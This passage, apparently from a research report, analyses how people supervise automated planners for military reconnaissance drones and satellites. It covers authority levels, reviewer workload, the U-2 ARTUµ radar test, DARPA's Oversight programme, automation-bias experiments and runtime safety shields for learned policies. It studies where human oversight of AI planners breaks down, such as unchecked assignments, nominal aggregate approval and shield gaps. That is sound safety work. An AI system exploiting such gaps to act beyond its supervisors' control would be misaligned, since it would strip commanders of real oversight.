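On this scale, consent is "approval", a veto is "override", and standing approval is either "full" or "inform". Under "inform", a commander could at least learn that a drone had left an area, but too late to prevent it.

The scale is incomplete unless it specifies what the subordinate is deciding, so Miller adds two more measures, the breadth of the delegated task and the number of resources that come with it. A planner with full authority over four drones has more power than one with full authority over a single camera, and a planner that may also decide what the drones look for has more still. Earlier scales of automation, such as the ten levels Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978, mostly described how independently a machine acts and left out the task.

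In Miller's example of a mission to photograph a target, the supervisor can order the whole mission or dictate each waypoint, and can give the software a different level of authority over each part. The software might need approval to launch an aircraft, have full authority over the flight to the target, and only recommend how to take the picture. Control is adjustable if the supervisor can also change these levels during the mission. A collection manager might approve every move while the area is quiet, then give the planner standing approval when the enemy starts launching missiles. It is safer for that approval to expire at a fixed time, because otherwise someone has to remember to withdraw it.

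Shneiderman (2020) puts automation and human control on separate scales, so more of one need not mean less of the other, and proposes that designers aim for a high level of both. A planner could make all 48 assignments an hour while showing its supervisor every uncovered area and letting them change a priority in seconds. That supervisor might have more control than a manager who assigns each drone by hand but can't see where the others are. Designers would still need experiments with operators to show whether a particular display achieves this goal.

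A veto can provide very little supervision when the supervisor lacks time to check each assignment before it takes effect. Suppose the planner issues four assignments together every five minutes, the supervisor has two minutes to object, and checking each assignment takes 90 seconds. The supervisor can check one, and the other three take effect unchecked. Over an hour, 36 of the 48 assignments would go unchecked, although the log would show an opportunity to object to every one. A six-minute window would allow time to check all four, but the planner replaces them after five. Miller warns that an intervention may come too late or make the system unstable, and leaves both problems to the supervisor.

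### Decisions that may warrant consent

A force can require a person's approval only for decisions that are hard to undo or that harm someone the planner's score leaves out. These decisions will differ between missions, but these five are reasonable candidates.

| Decision | Reason to ask a person first |
|---|---|
| Crossing a border | The flight may violate another state's sovereignty and provoke a response. Turning back does not undo the crossing. |
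| Legally restricted collection, such as watching a country's own citizens | The commander may have no legal power to order it, however useful the information would be. |
| Switching on a detectable radar | The signal can tell an enemy where the aircraft is and what it is interested in. |
| Risking an aircraft | The force may lose a crew, or a sensor that later tasks need. The planner's score may put too low a price on either. |
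| Dropping another commander's priority | That commander had no part in the decision and may know of a reason that is missing from the ranked list. |

*On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems in Low-UDR Operations* (Schaffner, 2016), a Sandia National Laboratories paper, supports keeping people involved in the last of these decisions. One sensor often sees only part of a developing situation, so the teams that run different sensors have to negotiate over who looks where. Schaffner argues that this takes communication and political skill as well as calculation. Two planners could exchange bids for a drone's time, but neither could reserve the next day's first flight for a disappointed commander unless someone had authorized it to.

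A list of decisions that need a person's approval works only for those the software can recognise. A planner with a good map can detect that a route crosses a border, but it may be unable to detect that a camera watching a road will also film the home of someone the law protects from surveillance.

The staff must also decide how much each approval covers. If a mission needs the radar on every pass, asking the reviewer each time would take up their attention without adding much judgement. The reviewer could instead approve use of the radar over area 7 until noon in one decision. This would in effect set a new authority limit, and the planner could use the radar within that limit without asking again.

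### How much one reviewer can check

Assume again that the four drones receive 48 assignments an hour and that a proper review takes 90 seconds. Reviewing all 48 takes 72 minutes, so one person falls 12 minutes further behind every hour. Two people could do it in 36 minutes each, but if they divided the drones, neither would be checking the whole team.

Suppose instead that a person must approve only the assignments that fall into the table's categories, and that there are eight of these an hour. Review then takes 12 minutes of each hour and leaves 48 for watching the team as a whole. The reviewer can still fall behind, because difficult decisions tend to arrive together. If a missile launcher appears near a border, new assignments for all four drones may need approval within the same five minutes, and reviewing them would take six minutes.

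The force loses the chance to catch ordinary mistakes in the other 40 assignments, which nobody reviews. The table sorts decisions by the harm they could do, not by how likely they are to be wrong. For example, the planner may send two drones to area 2 and leave area 1 empty. If this crosses no border, uses no radar and takes no unusual risk, the planner would never send it for review. If 5% of assignments are poor and these are spread evenly, about two of the 40 will be poor each hour. Nobody will check any of the 40 against what the collection manager knows about informal requests or nearby patrols. Because the reviewer sees only exceptional cases, they may also lose a sense of what the planner normally does.

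Checking a random sample of four of the 40 recovers some of this, and adds six minutes to bring the total to 18. If two of the 40 are poor each hour, the sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one in a given hour and about an 82% chance over eight hours. Sampling can therefore reveal a persistent fault within a shift, if the reviewer recognises it, but it will miss most individual errors. The display also has to show what the other drones were doing at the time.

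### The U-2 test

The U-2 Federal Laboratory, a software team at Beale Air Force Base in California, developed ARTUµ, the trained program that controlled a U-2's radar during a flight at the base on December 15, 2020. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Old dog teaches DOD new tricks*, the service's acquisition chief, Will Roper, had given the laboratory the challenge only two months earlier.

The laboratory adapted MuZero, an algorithm from the AI company DeepMind that learns to play games without first knowing the rules. DeepMind told Kahn that it had no part in the project (*Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots*, 2020). In training, the program gained points for finding enemy targets and lost points if the simulated U-2 was shot down. The U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot* reports over half a million simulated training runs, while Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points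 To Future Applications* cites Roper for a figure of more than one million.

The flight was a reconnaissance mission during a simulated missile strike. After takeoff, the pilot handed control of the radar to the program, ARTUµ. ARTUµ used the radar to look for missile launchers on the ground, and the pilot used it to look for hostile aircraft. ARTUµ decided which search to use the radar for at any moment.

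The evidence is fairly clear that the pilot could not overrule ARTUµ's radar decisions. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020) quotes Roper's account that there was "no pilot override" and that ARTUµ made the final decisions on the radar. An Air Force spokesman, Josh Benedetti, said that the designers had deliberately left out a manual override "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment". The pilot, whom the Air Force identified only by the call sign Vudu, called the program's role "very narrow" and said, "For the most part I was still very much the pilot in command." These accounts are compatible, since the pilot flew the aircraft while the program allocated the radar. They leave unclear whether the pilot could have shut the program down altogether, as opposed to reversing one of its choices.

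ARTUµ had complete control of the U-2's radar, but its access to other subsystems was switched off. Roper compared the design to a breaker box, whose switches cut power to parts of a house, and said operators could "choose what AI won't do". Aviation Week reported that the program had no control over the aircraft's other sensors. A U-2's passive receivers are often used to direct its radar, so this restriction may have reduced the program's performance. The Air Force's release is harder to reconcile with these limits because it also gives ARTUµ responsibility for "tactical navigation", without explaining what that involved.

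The scenario was heavily staged. The Air Force called it "precisely constructed" and said that ARTUµ's opponent was another computer algorithm, so no real adversary was trying to deceive the program. Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an air power research group, told Breaking Defense that the announcement didn't give enough detail to establish the program's limits. He suspected that the testers had used a proven algorithm as a baseline, with targets that the operators knew and ARTUµ did not. The War Zone noted that U-2s don't usually carry a traditional air search radar, which leaves some doubt about how realistic the pilot's share of the work was. The flight is good evidence that a trained program can run a sensor on a real aircraft, but it provides little evidence of how well the pilot and program would work together in combat.

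On Miller's scale, ARTUµ had at least "inform" authority and possibly "full", over one resource and a narrow task. People approved its limits and the scoring behind its choices, but not the individual radar decisions. Whoever chose the scoring penalty for losing the aircraft effectively decided, before takeoff, how much danger the pilot would face. In an invented example, the program gets 1 point for each launcher it finds and loses 10 if the aircraft is shot down. Another minute of searching should find 0.3 launchers on average but adds 2 percentage points to the chance of being shot down. The expected gain is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the program keeps the radar searching for launchers. With a penalty of 20, the result is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the program gives the radar to the pilot.

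Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics and a spokesperson for Stop Killer Robots, objected that the reconnaissance in the exercise helped select targets for a missile strike. He saw only a small step from there to software directing lethal action. He also told Kahn that acting at "machine speed" makes human oversight meaningless. That is a strong objection to relying on a pilot's consent for each radar decision, because the pilot could hardly give it in time. It is weaker against the breaker box and the scoring, because people set those before the flight and could take as long as they needed. But neither would have helped a pilot who realised mid-flight that the program was making a mistake.

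### Supervising a thousand targets

ARTUµ shared one radar with one pilot. DARPA's *Oversight* programme aims to develop software that would use satellites to keep up to 1,000 targets in "constant custody". Custody means knowing where a target is, accurately enough for the mission. DARPA wants the software to do the tracking "with the operator overseeing at an aggregate level".

DARPA's *Oversight Program Aims to Make Space Domain More Tactically Relevant* (2023) describes algorithms that would try to detect changes in a target's behaviour and retask suitable satellites automatically. The agency's reason for automating this is that satellite tasking now relies on individual operators at ground stations, which causes delays and won't scale to large numbers of targets. The programme manager, Lael Rudd, said that success would let the military track important targets with fewer operators than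 it needs today.

SpaceNews' *BAE Systems wins $16 million DARPA award to advance autonomous satellite tasking* gives an example of the intended behaviour. A satellite detects a ship transmitting inside a controlled area of ocean. Without waiting for human planners, software on board informs other spacecraft and moves the ship up the custody list, changing a priority as well as an assignment.

DARPA chose three companies for the first phase in March 2023 and planned to move the technology to spacecraft in orbit by fiscal year 2026. Progress seems to have been slower. *BAE Systems to advance autonomous space-based surveillance tech for DARPA* (ADS Advance, December 2025) reported that BAE Systems, one of the three, had won a $16 million contract for the second phase. BAE's first-phase work ran in simulation, with representative models of satellites and sensors. The second phase would use larger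 constellations and more realistic simulations, and put the technology on satellites and at ground stations. DARPA originally planned a year for that phase, and a year from December 2025 runs past the end of fiscal 2026.

It is also unclear how much of Oversight is a learned planner. SpaceNews called the software "AI-enabled", but DARPA refers to existing research on optimising resources, which could mean hand-written rules. Approval poses much the same problem whether the planner is learned or follows such rules.

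One reason to delegate this widely is the number of decisions involved. If each of 1,000 targets needs a look every ten minutes, there are 6,000 assignments an hour, and reviewing each for 90 seconds would take 150 people working without a break. Asking for approval of only 1% of them would still require 90 minutes of review an hour, more than one person can do. A force that required consent for each look would in practice watch far fewer targets. Commanders also already delegate many decisions, including the final choice of aircraft.

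Schaffner's 2016 paper offers a way to judge which collection is suitable for automation, by comparing how much understanding a system must provide with how much data it needs to do so. A missile-warning radar is used to answer a narrow question from a few signals, so people can safely leave more of the work to software. A drone filming a town may be needed to answer almost any question about what people there are doing, and Schaffner thought that this required a human operator. Software has since become much better at interpreting images, but the distinction still helps with Oversight. Keeping track of a known ship is a narrow task. But whenever the software reordered the list, it would be answering a much broader question, such as whether the ship's unusual course matters more than a missile launcher elsewhere.

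The objection to aggregate supervision is that the operator approves in name only. Suppose the display shows that 97% of targets are in custody. The operator can't tell whether the thirty missing targets are all fishing boats or include the six launchers the commander cares about most. The operator could accept the figure every hour without making a decision about any target. If something went wrong, the operator would be on record as the person in charge despite having had no way to prevent it.

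That objection is convincing against a single percentage, but an aggregate display can show more. It could list the missing targets by priority, show which ones the software recently moved down and why, and let the operator move them back. A developer can test whether this gives operators real control by running a simulation in which the software drops an important target and checking whether they notice and can restore it in time. DARPA's public descriptions don't specify what the operator would see or be able to change, so outsiders can't yet judge which kind of supervision Oversight would provide.

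A compromise would let the software reorder targets that belong to the same commander and have similar priority, but require it to ask before dropping a top-priority target or one that belongs to another commander. If that produced eight questions an hour, one operator could answer them in 12 minutes, as in the four-drone case. The questions would cover about one assignment in 750. The other 5,992 would depend on the weights and limits, so the commander would need to examine those settings far more carefully than for a team of four drones.

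## How well people supervise automated planners

A reviewer with 90 seconds to check an assignment may still approve a bad one. Several experiments have tested how well people supervise automated planners, mostly with simulated drones. Many measured how well the mission went or how the operator felt about it, which is easier than counting the planner's mistakes that the operator caught.

### Guiding a search

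Cummings, How and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, put one person in charge of four simulated vehicles. Two drones and a boat searched for moving targets, which an armed drone could attack. The planner, built at MIT and Aurora Flight Sciences, ran on the vehicles themselves and worked like an auction. Each vehicle bid on a task according to how much the task would add to the score of its own plan, and the highest bidder took it.

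The operator decided which tasks belonged in the plan and could add areas to search, but could not choose which vehicle went there. The operator had to approve each new task list before the vehicles received it, and the vehicles then swapped tasks without further approval. The researchers described the operator as "on the loop", but this arrangement amounts to consent for the list and standing approval for the individual assignments.

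Thirty-one people trained for about half an hour and then ran three ten-minute missions, in which the software offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Only nine consistently followed the instruction to evaluate the plans when prompted. The researchers left the other 22 out of the analysis. They compared the nine with a single operator who accepted every plan, usually within half a second, and never added a search area, which in effect showed what the planner would do alone.

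The nine found up to 50% more targets than the obedient operator, and over 20% more at every interval between plans. They also searched up to 30% more area when plans arrived every 30 or 45 seconds, but not significantly more at 120 seconds. They made no measurable difference to tracking or to the number of hostile targets destroyed. The planner tracked its targets 79–99% of the time.

The planner's short horizon helps explain this pattern. When it searched, it planned only four waypoints ahead because the calculation grows exponentially with path length. It could therefore neglect a distant corner of the map. People could see the whole map and judge where a target might be hiding and when to look again. Tracking depends on fast, precise calculations of position and speed, which the software already did well.

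The 50% figure is an optimistic estimate of what supervision adds, because the nine participants had performed significantly better than the 22 whom the researchers excluded. The nine also played more video games than average and had no military experience, whereas participants who had served tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles. A force could not assume that its own staff would behave like the nine. In earlier work cited by Cummings and colleagues, operators who refused to work with the software made the whole system perform worse and increased their own workload.

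The nine participants were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which earlier studies found that performance drops. This measure excludes time spent only watching the screen. The participants changed about 30% of the proposed plans, so they were clearly paying attention, but the researchers had not planted any faulty plans for them to find.

### Changing what the planner values

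Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, used the same simulator to test whether operators should be able to change the planner's weights during a mission. They divided 30 people, only one of whom had military experience, into three groups:

- One group used a planner with fixed weights.
- One group could select a single top priority at a time from a list of five, which were covering area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel.
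- One group could select any combination of the five.

Selected priorities had a weight of 1 and unselected ones had 0.05. Destroying hostile targets instead had a weight of 0 when unselected, so that the planner would not plan attacks without permission. Everyone ran two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes.

The three groups performed about equally well overall, but the people who could combine priorities rated their own performance and confidence highest. They had a better grasp of the situation in some respects. For example, they were better than the fixed-weight group at relabelling unknown targets when new intelligence arrived, and they sometimes answered messages faster, which suggests that they had attention to spare.

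The single-priority group changed its settings an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for the group that could combine priorities. The single-priority group found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when searching was the top priority. But three of its ten members destroyed a hostile target when their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If the interface had made no difference, there would have been about a 9% chance of all three being in the same group, so this result is suggestive but not conclusive. Clare and colleagues suspect that the constant switching created more opportunities for error, though they could not rule out inexperience or poor training.

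The mistake happened even though this system could not launch a weapon without the operator's approval. This suggests that in intelligence collection, the software should enforce a prohibition such as "no radar near the border" as a separate limit. An operator who has just told the planner to put one goal above everything else may forget a restriction that still applies.

People may like an interface that doesn't help them perform better. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and others in which six people planned drone missions in advance. They preferred the version that gave them the most control over the weights, but the best plans, judged by target value and mission time, came from a version with fixed weights. The participants may have been pursuing goals the score didn't measure, such as avoiding risk. Even a member of the group that could combine priorities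 complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

*Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) examined preferences in a setting closer to intelligence work. Twenty-seven people each played an analyst aboard a surveillance aircraft, looking for enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels off San Diego. An autonomous pilot flew the aircraft in one of four modes. Participants disliked the mode in which the pilot could refuse a requested waypoint without giving a reason. They clearly preferred the mode that left them in charge of the route while the software helped keep the aircraft out of range of enemy weapons. The researchers reported opinions of the modes and cautioned that the study's design limited comparisons between them, so the preferred mode did not necessarily produce the best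 intelligence.

### Noticing, recognising and acting in time

To stop a bad assignment, a supervisor with a veto must notice it, recognise that it is bad and cancel it in time. Suppose the probabilities of success at these steps are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, each assuming success at the earlier steps. The chance of stopping the assignment is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, or about half, even though the supervisor is fairly good at every step.

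The supervisor may miss a faulty assignment while looking at another drone, or may not recognise the fault because it depends on something the display leaves out, such as a nearby patrol. They may also act too late because they spend most of the time limit confirming the fault, and a badly timed cancellation can itself do harm.

On these numbers, an alert that made the supervisor notice everything would raise the share of errors stopped from 50% to 63%. Unlimited time to act would raise it to 56%, and perfect recognition to 72%. The chance of recognising an error could be much lower than 0.7 when the fault lies in what the drones do together. If two drones both go to area 2, for example, the supervisor might have only a 0.2 chance of recognising that area 1 is now empty, and would then stop about one such error in seven.

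Supervisors also cancel good assignments. Suppose 50 of 1,000 assignments are bad, and the supervisor stops 25 of them but also cancels 4% of the 950 good ones. The supervisor has then made 38 mistaken cancellations and only 25 correct ones. A supervisor who learns this could reasonably decide to intervene less, and would then let more bad assignments through.

### Automation bias and explanations

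Automation bias is the tendency to accept software's answer instead of checking the facts. It leads people to accept wrong advice, which researchers call misuse. The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, is called disuse. A person with well-calibrated trust avoids both by relying on the software where it is reliable and checking it where it isn't.

One proposed remedy is transparency, which means showing people how the software reached its advice. In an experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 simulated missions. For each mission, they chose between two unmanned vehicles by comparing how long each would take to travel, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could discover it. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions,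 the display also showed which environmental factors the software had taken into account and how each had changed its calculation.

With the fuller display, people made more accurate and faster decisions, reported less workload and trusted the software more. A rise in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more errors, however. In this invented example, the software's advice is right in 150 missions and wrong in 50:

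| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 135 of 150 | 30 of 50 | 165 (82.5%) |
| Fuller display, first possibility | 147 of 150 | 30 of 50 | 177 (88.5%) |
| Fuller display, second possibility | 135 of 150 | 42 of 50 | 177 (88.5%) |

A person's accuracy can rise by the same amount whether they accept more of the software's correct advice or reject more of its wrong advice, but they catch more of its mistakes only in the second case. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in two of their earlier experiments, the benefit came more from people accepting correct advice. In another study they cite, by Bhaskara and others, people with more transparent software rejected less of its wrong advice. However, a systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes an experiment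 in which greater transparency led people both to accept more correct advice and to reject more wrong advice. Explanations can therefore improve error detection, but not reliably, so a military buyer should ask a developer for the acceptance rate for correct advice and the rejection rate for wrong advice separately.

People may also ignore an explanation. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let participants decide on each mission whether to see the fuller display, on the theory that people who ask for information are more likely to use it. The first of their two experiments had 73 participants, and the software was right 80% of the time. Across both experiments, people chose the fuller display on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a wrong decision would have worse consequences for them. Neither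 having the choice nor always seeing the fuller display improved accuracy in these experiments, although always seeing it made decisions faster. The researchers' combined analysis of their work still favours fuller displays.

Transparency may help least when the software is usually right. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* varied both how reliable the software was and how transparent it was. Tatasciore and colleagues report that more transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable software but not from the highly reliable software, perhaps because people using the latter didn't examine the explanation closely enough. This is a problem for collection, since a force would presumably field only a planner that is usually right.

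Confidence displays have a similar weakness. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 participants also saw a label rating the software's confidence in each recommendation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They rejected more wrong advice when the rating was lower, but also more correct advice, and the labels had no overall effect on accuracy. In an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots' decisions about ice on aircraft, confidence information made the pilots less prone to automation bias, but a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, including correct advice. A collection staff could instead treat low confidence as a reason to check the assignment against other information, if there is time.

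### Alerts, advisers, training and more staff

Too many alerts can overload a supervisor or lead the supervisor to ignore them. In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose what to highlight for someone overseeing four delivery drones. Each drone has eight readings, such as battery level and rotor condition, so the supervisor has 32 to watch. The program lost points when the supervisor's picture of the drones was out of date, with a larger penalty for important readings. It also lost points for every highlight.

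The program often highlighted the right thing, but it sometimes missed a critical situation. The researchers have so far tested it only with a simulation of where a person would look. Even a good alerting program would mainly help with the first step of a veto, which is noticing the bad assignment. If it raised the chance of noticing from 0.8 to 0.95 in the earlier example, the supervisor would stop 60% of bad assignments instead of 50%. The program would not help with an error that changes none of the readings it monitors.

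Touch signals may help when people's eyes are busy. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people who monitored autonomous ground and air vehicles reported better awareness and no more workload with touch signals than with visual ones alone. The researchers measured awareness with a rating scale, so the result is evidence that people felt better informed, but weaker evidence that they would stop more errors.

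Cook and Smallman (2013) point out in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* that an alerting program is also one more system to supervise. They interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems and concluded that existing displays did not meet operators' needs and were unlikely to suit people supervising several vehicles. They also noted the limited success of US Air Force attempts to give each operator more vehicles.

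Software can also advise the supervisor on what to do next. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built an adviser for an operator using six simulated drones to search for missing people. They recorded operators at work, generated about 1,000 variations on those recordings, and trained a model on them to predict the long-term effect of each action. During a search, the adviser showed the operator up to three recommended actions, such as checking a possible sighting or changing how the drones scanned an area, and the operator could ignore them.

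Forty people took part in two batches. The first batch worked without the adviser and supplied the training data, and the second worked both with and without it. With the adviser, operators found 20% more targets and searched 26.2% more of the area. Their workload scores hardly changed, at 57.5 with the adviser and 58.9 without. They adjusted the scanning settings 6.75 times per mission with the adviser, compared with 2.25 without it, and 4.25 of the 6.75 changes came directly from the advice.

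This is good evidence that a learned adviser can make an operator more effective. The operators followed most of its recommendations, but the researchers did not include deliberately wrong ones, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rejected bad advice. Trust ratings can't show this either. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), people who used an AI assistant to assess casualties from drone images reported less workload and gave it an average trust score of 4.64, but high trust helps only if the assistant is reliable.

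Training should help people recognise errors, but these experiments provide little evidence of how much. The MIT participants trained for less than an hour. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes feedback that could be part of training, in which people whose trust was inappropriate were told to slow down and check the display. Giving such feedback requires knowing how reliable the advice is. Researchers know this because they wrote the missions. A collection staff may never find out what was in an area that no drone watched, so the feedback would have to come from exercises with known answers.

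More staff would help if lack of attention were the main problem. In the veto example, two supervisors working independently would stop about 75% of bad assignments between them, compared with 50% for one. If both use the same display and fail to recognise the same 30% of errors, they would stop only 65%. A second supervisor therefore adds more if they know something the first does not, such as where the patrols are. Cook and Smallman describe a US plan to instead have one supervisor, helped by automation, do work that two or three people did. How many drones one person can manage depends heavily on the work each drone requires. Barr and colleagues cite research in which operators with demanding control tasks could handle two drones, but even experienced operators had difficulty with three or more.

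### From written rules to learned planners

The planner in the MIT experiments and the one that assigned areas to drones in the search for missing people both followed written rules. The findings about people should still apply to learned planners, because the people supervising them will also have limited attention, need time to decide and tend to accept advice from software that is usually right. Guiding a learned planner's search may also help if the planner is short-sighted and accepts guidance.

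Recognising a bad assignment will probably be harder with a learned planner. The software in the 2025 transparency experiments made errors by overlooking a factor or miscalculating its effect, and the fuller display made the omission or the wrong number visible. Because that display accurately described the calculation, a careful person could find the fault. A learned policy has no such list of steps to show. An explanation generated afterwards might name sensible factors that had little to do with the choice, which could make a bad assignment easier to accept.

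The MIT operators also never faced the team-level failures that can occur when separately trained drones work together. The auction guarantees that vehicles won't take conflicting tasks if they can all communicate, and the planner gave a vehicle no extra credit for searching ground that another would cover. The operators could add a task and compare the resulting schedule with the current one before approving it. With a learned policy that chooses one step at a time, they would have only a forecast to compare.

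A fielded planner's errors may follow a different pattern from those in the experiments. The advice was wrong in a fifth to a quarter of the missions in the Tatasciore experiments, and in three of every eight in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. People in the 2025 experiments also learned after every mission whether the advice had been right. A fielded planner should be wrong less often, and its supervisor may rarely learn whether it was right. Its errors could also come in clusters, as when VISTA, the satellite-tracking planner, did badly on a band of orbits that it had not trained on. A supervisor might therefore come to trust the planner after hundreds of good assignments and then face a run of bad ones. An update could also change how the planner behaves while the supervisor still expects the old behavior.

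People may start out trusting learned software more than rule-based software. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), participants rated their trust in an agent trained by reinforcement learning at 3.54 on average, compared with 3.04 for a rule-based agent. The higher rating may have been justified, since participants also found the learned agent easier to work with, but greater trust could make its rare mistakes harder to catch.

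A force could measure this directly in an exercise by adding bad assignments to a learned planner's output, including some that are bad only in combination, and counting both how many the supervisors stop and how many good assignments they cancel. The test would be slow because it needs many planted errors, and planting them too often would put the supervisors on their guard. With only 20 errors, a supervisor who stops half on average could easily stop anywhere from 6 to 14. Measuring the rate to within seven percentage points would take about 200 errors. If 5% of assignments were bad, that would require 4,000 assignments, or about 83 hours at the four-drone team's rate of 48 an hour. If 1% were bad, it would take about 417 hours.

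## Checking a plan before it runs and a finding before it is used

Supervisors miss many of a planner's mistakes, so a force needs other ways to catch them. A plan check tests whether a proposed assignment is permitted and sensible. A finding check tests whether the information collected is reliable enough to act on. Passing one check is little evidence of passing the other. For example, a drone can fly a legal route and photograph a farm vehicle that an analyst mistakes for a missile launcher.

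### From a list of rules to a runtime check

Suppose the planner proposes sending drone 3 to area 9 for 20 minutes. Simple software can use facts the staff already has to check whether another aircraft has booked the same airspace, whether the route enters a restricted area, whether another task has claimed the drone and whether the drone has enough fuel. If the flight takes 12 minutes each way and the drone must land with 10 minutes of fuel in reserve, it needs 54 minutes of fuel. If it has only 50, the software rejects the assignment or shortens the watch to 16 minutes.

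Anyone can trace such a rejection to its cause. But the check can fail if its data is wrong or out of date. For example, the software's map may not yet show a restricted area declared an hour ago.

Simulation helps when the facts are uncertain. The staff could simulate the same flight 1,000 times with different winds. If the drone uses some of its reserve in 80 runs, the risk of that is about 8%, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. A simulation of all four drones could also show how often area 1 is left empty.

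A learned policy that chooses one step at a time may depart from the route that was checked before take-off, so that check can't cover every assignment. A runtime check repeats the test at each step and blocks or replaces any action that breaks a stated rule. Its designer also has to choose the replacement with care, because staying put is safe when a drone has plenty of fuel but dangerous when it is running out.

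### How a shield works

A shield is a runtime check that uses a model of what each action may lead to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes placing one either before the policy, where it gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the policy, where it overwrites the policy's choice only if that choice is unsafe.

The model matters because a drone may have enough fuel now but be about to fly somewhere it can't return from. In one simple design, the shield allows action a in situation s only if

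Σ P(s′ | s, a) < p

where the sum covers every next situation s′ that breaks a rule, and p is the largest risk the designer will accept. If p is 5%, the shield blocks a flight to area 9 with an 8% risk and allows a flight to area 3 with a 2% risk. It doesn't need to examine the neural network, so it can work with a policy that nobody can interpret.

*Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024) tested this on one simulated imaging satellite, with support from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Every three minutes, a learned policy chose whether to charge the batteries, slow the wheels that turn the spacecraft, or take images in one of two ways. Over three orbits, it had to take at least five images without letting stored power fall below 20% or wheel speed rise above 80% of the maximum.

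A full description of a spacecraft can need thousands of variables. The researchers reduced it to 100 situations, defined by rotation rate, wheel speed and stored power, and estimated the probabilities by simulating each action 10,000 times in each situation. They accepted a risk of 5% per action and tested each combination of policy and shield in 1,000 simulated runs. These are the results for the simplest shield:

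| How the policy was trained and used | Task completed | Limit broken | Spacecraft failed | Actions replaced in a successful run, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only, no shield | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% | – |
| Task only, shield added after training | 79.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 13.6 |
| Task and limits, no shield | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% | – |
| Task and limits, shield added after training | 85.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 3.7 |
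| Task and limits, shield on during training | 74.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 48.6 |

The shield nearly eliminated violations but made the imaging somewhat worse. Imaging suffered least when the policy learned the limits in training and the shield was added afterward. When the shield was on during training, the policy came to depend on it, and the shield replaced more than half of the policy's actions. Training did not penalise replaced actions, so it did little to discourage them. A supervisor should therefore track replaced actions as well as violations, because a policy can have a low violation rate while still repeatedly choosing actions that would break the rules.

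This shield limits the risk of each action, not of the whole mission, so its guarantee is weaker than the test results suggest. If each of 90 actions carried a 5% risk, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or about 99%. The violation rate in the tests was far lower, presumably because most actions carried much less risk than the limit allowed. Reed and colleagues also tried two stricter shields. One rejected actions that led to situations with no safe way out, and the other considered risk over a longer period. Both performed much like the simple one. A traditional shield, which accepts no risk, rejected every action.

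Any such guarantee also applies to the model, not the spacecraft. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model automatically and computes the shield once, before training, but demonstrates this in small grid worlds whose rules the software already has. A force would have to model its own drones, the weather and the enemy, and any mistake in that model would carry over to the shield.

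### Safe alone, unsafe together

Separate shields can fail in the same way as separate authority limits. Suppose drones 1 and 2 are both watching area 1, and a team rule requires at least one of them to stay. If each drone's shield treats leaving as harmless, both may go to check a new sighting. If each shield instead blocks any action that would break the rule if the other drone left, neither can ever leave to check the sighting.

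*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) analyses a problem of this form. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. Cautious separate shields allow only (0, 0), so the team loses the safe pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), one of which has the highest reward.

A central shield that sees both choices can allow all three safe pairs. But like a single controller, it needs timely reports from every drone, and it quickly becomes hard to compute. With 12 possible areas and 10 possible fuel levels, one drone has 120 possible situations, and four drones together have 120⁴, or about 207 million. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) explain in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that the work of computing a shield generally grows exponentially with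 the number of variables.

Both papers solve it with promises between agents. In the drone example, drone 2's shield would require drone 2 to stay, so drone 1's shield could let drone 1 leave. Adalat and colleagues' software proves in advance that a set of promises enforces the team rule and that the agents can keep them all, so the agents don't need a central controller to approve each move. During training, the software chooses whichever proven set earns the team the most reward.

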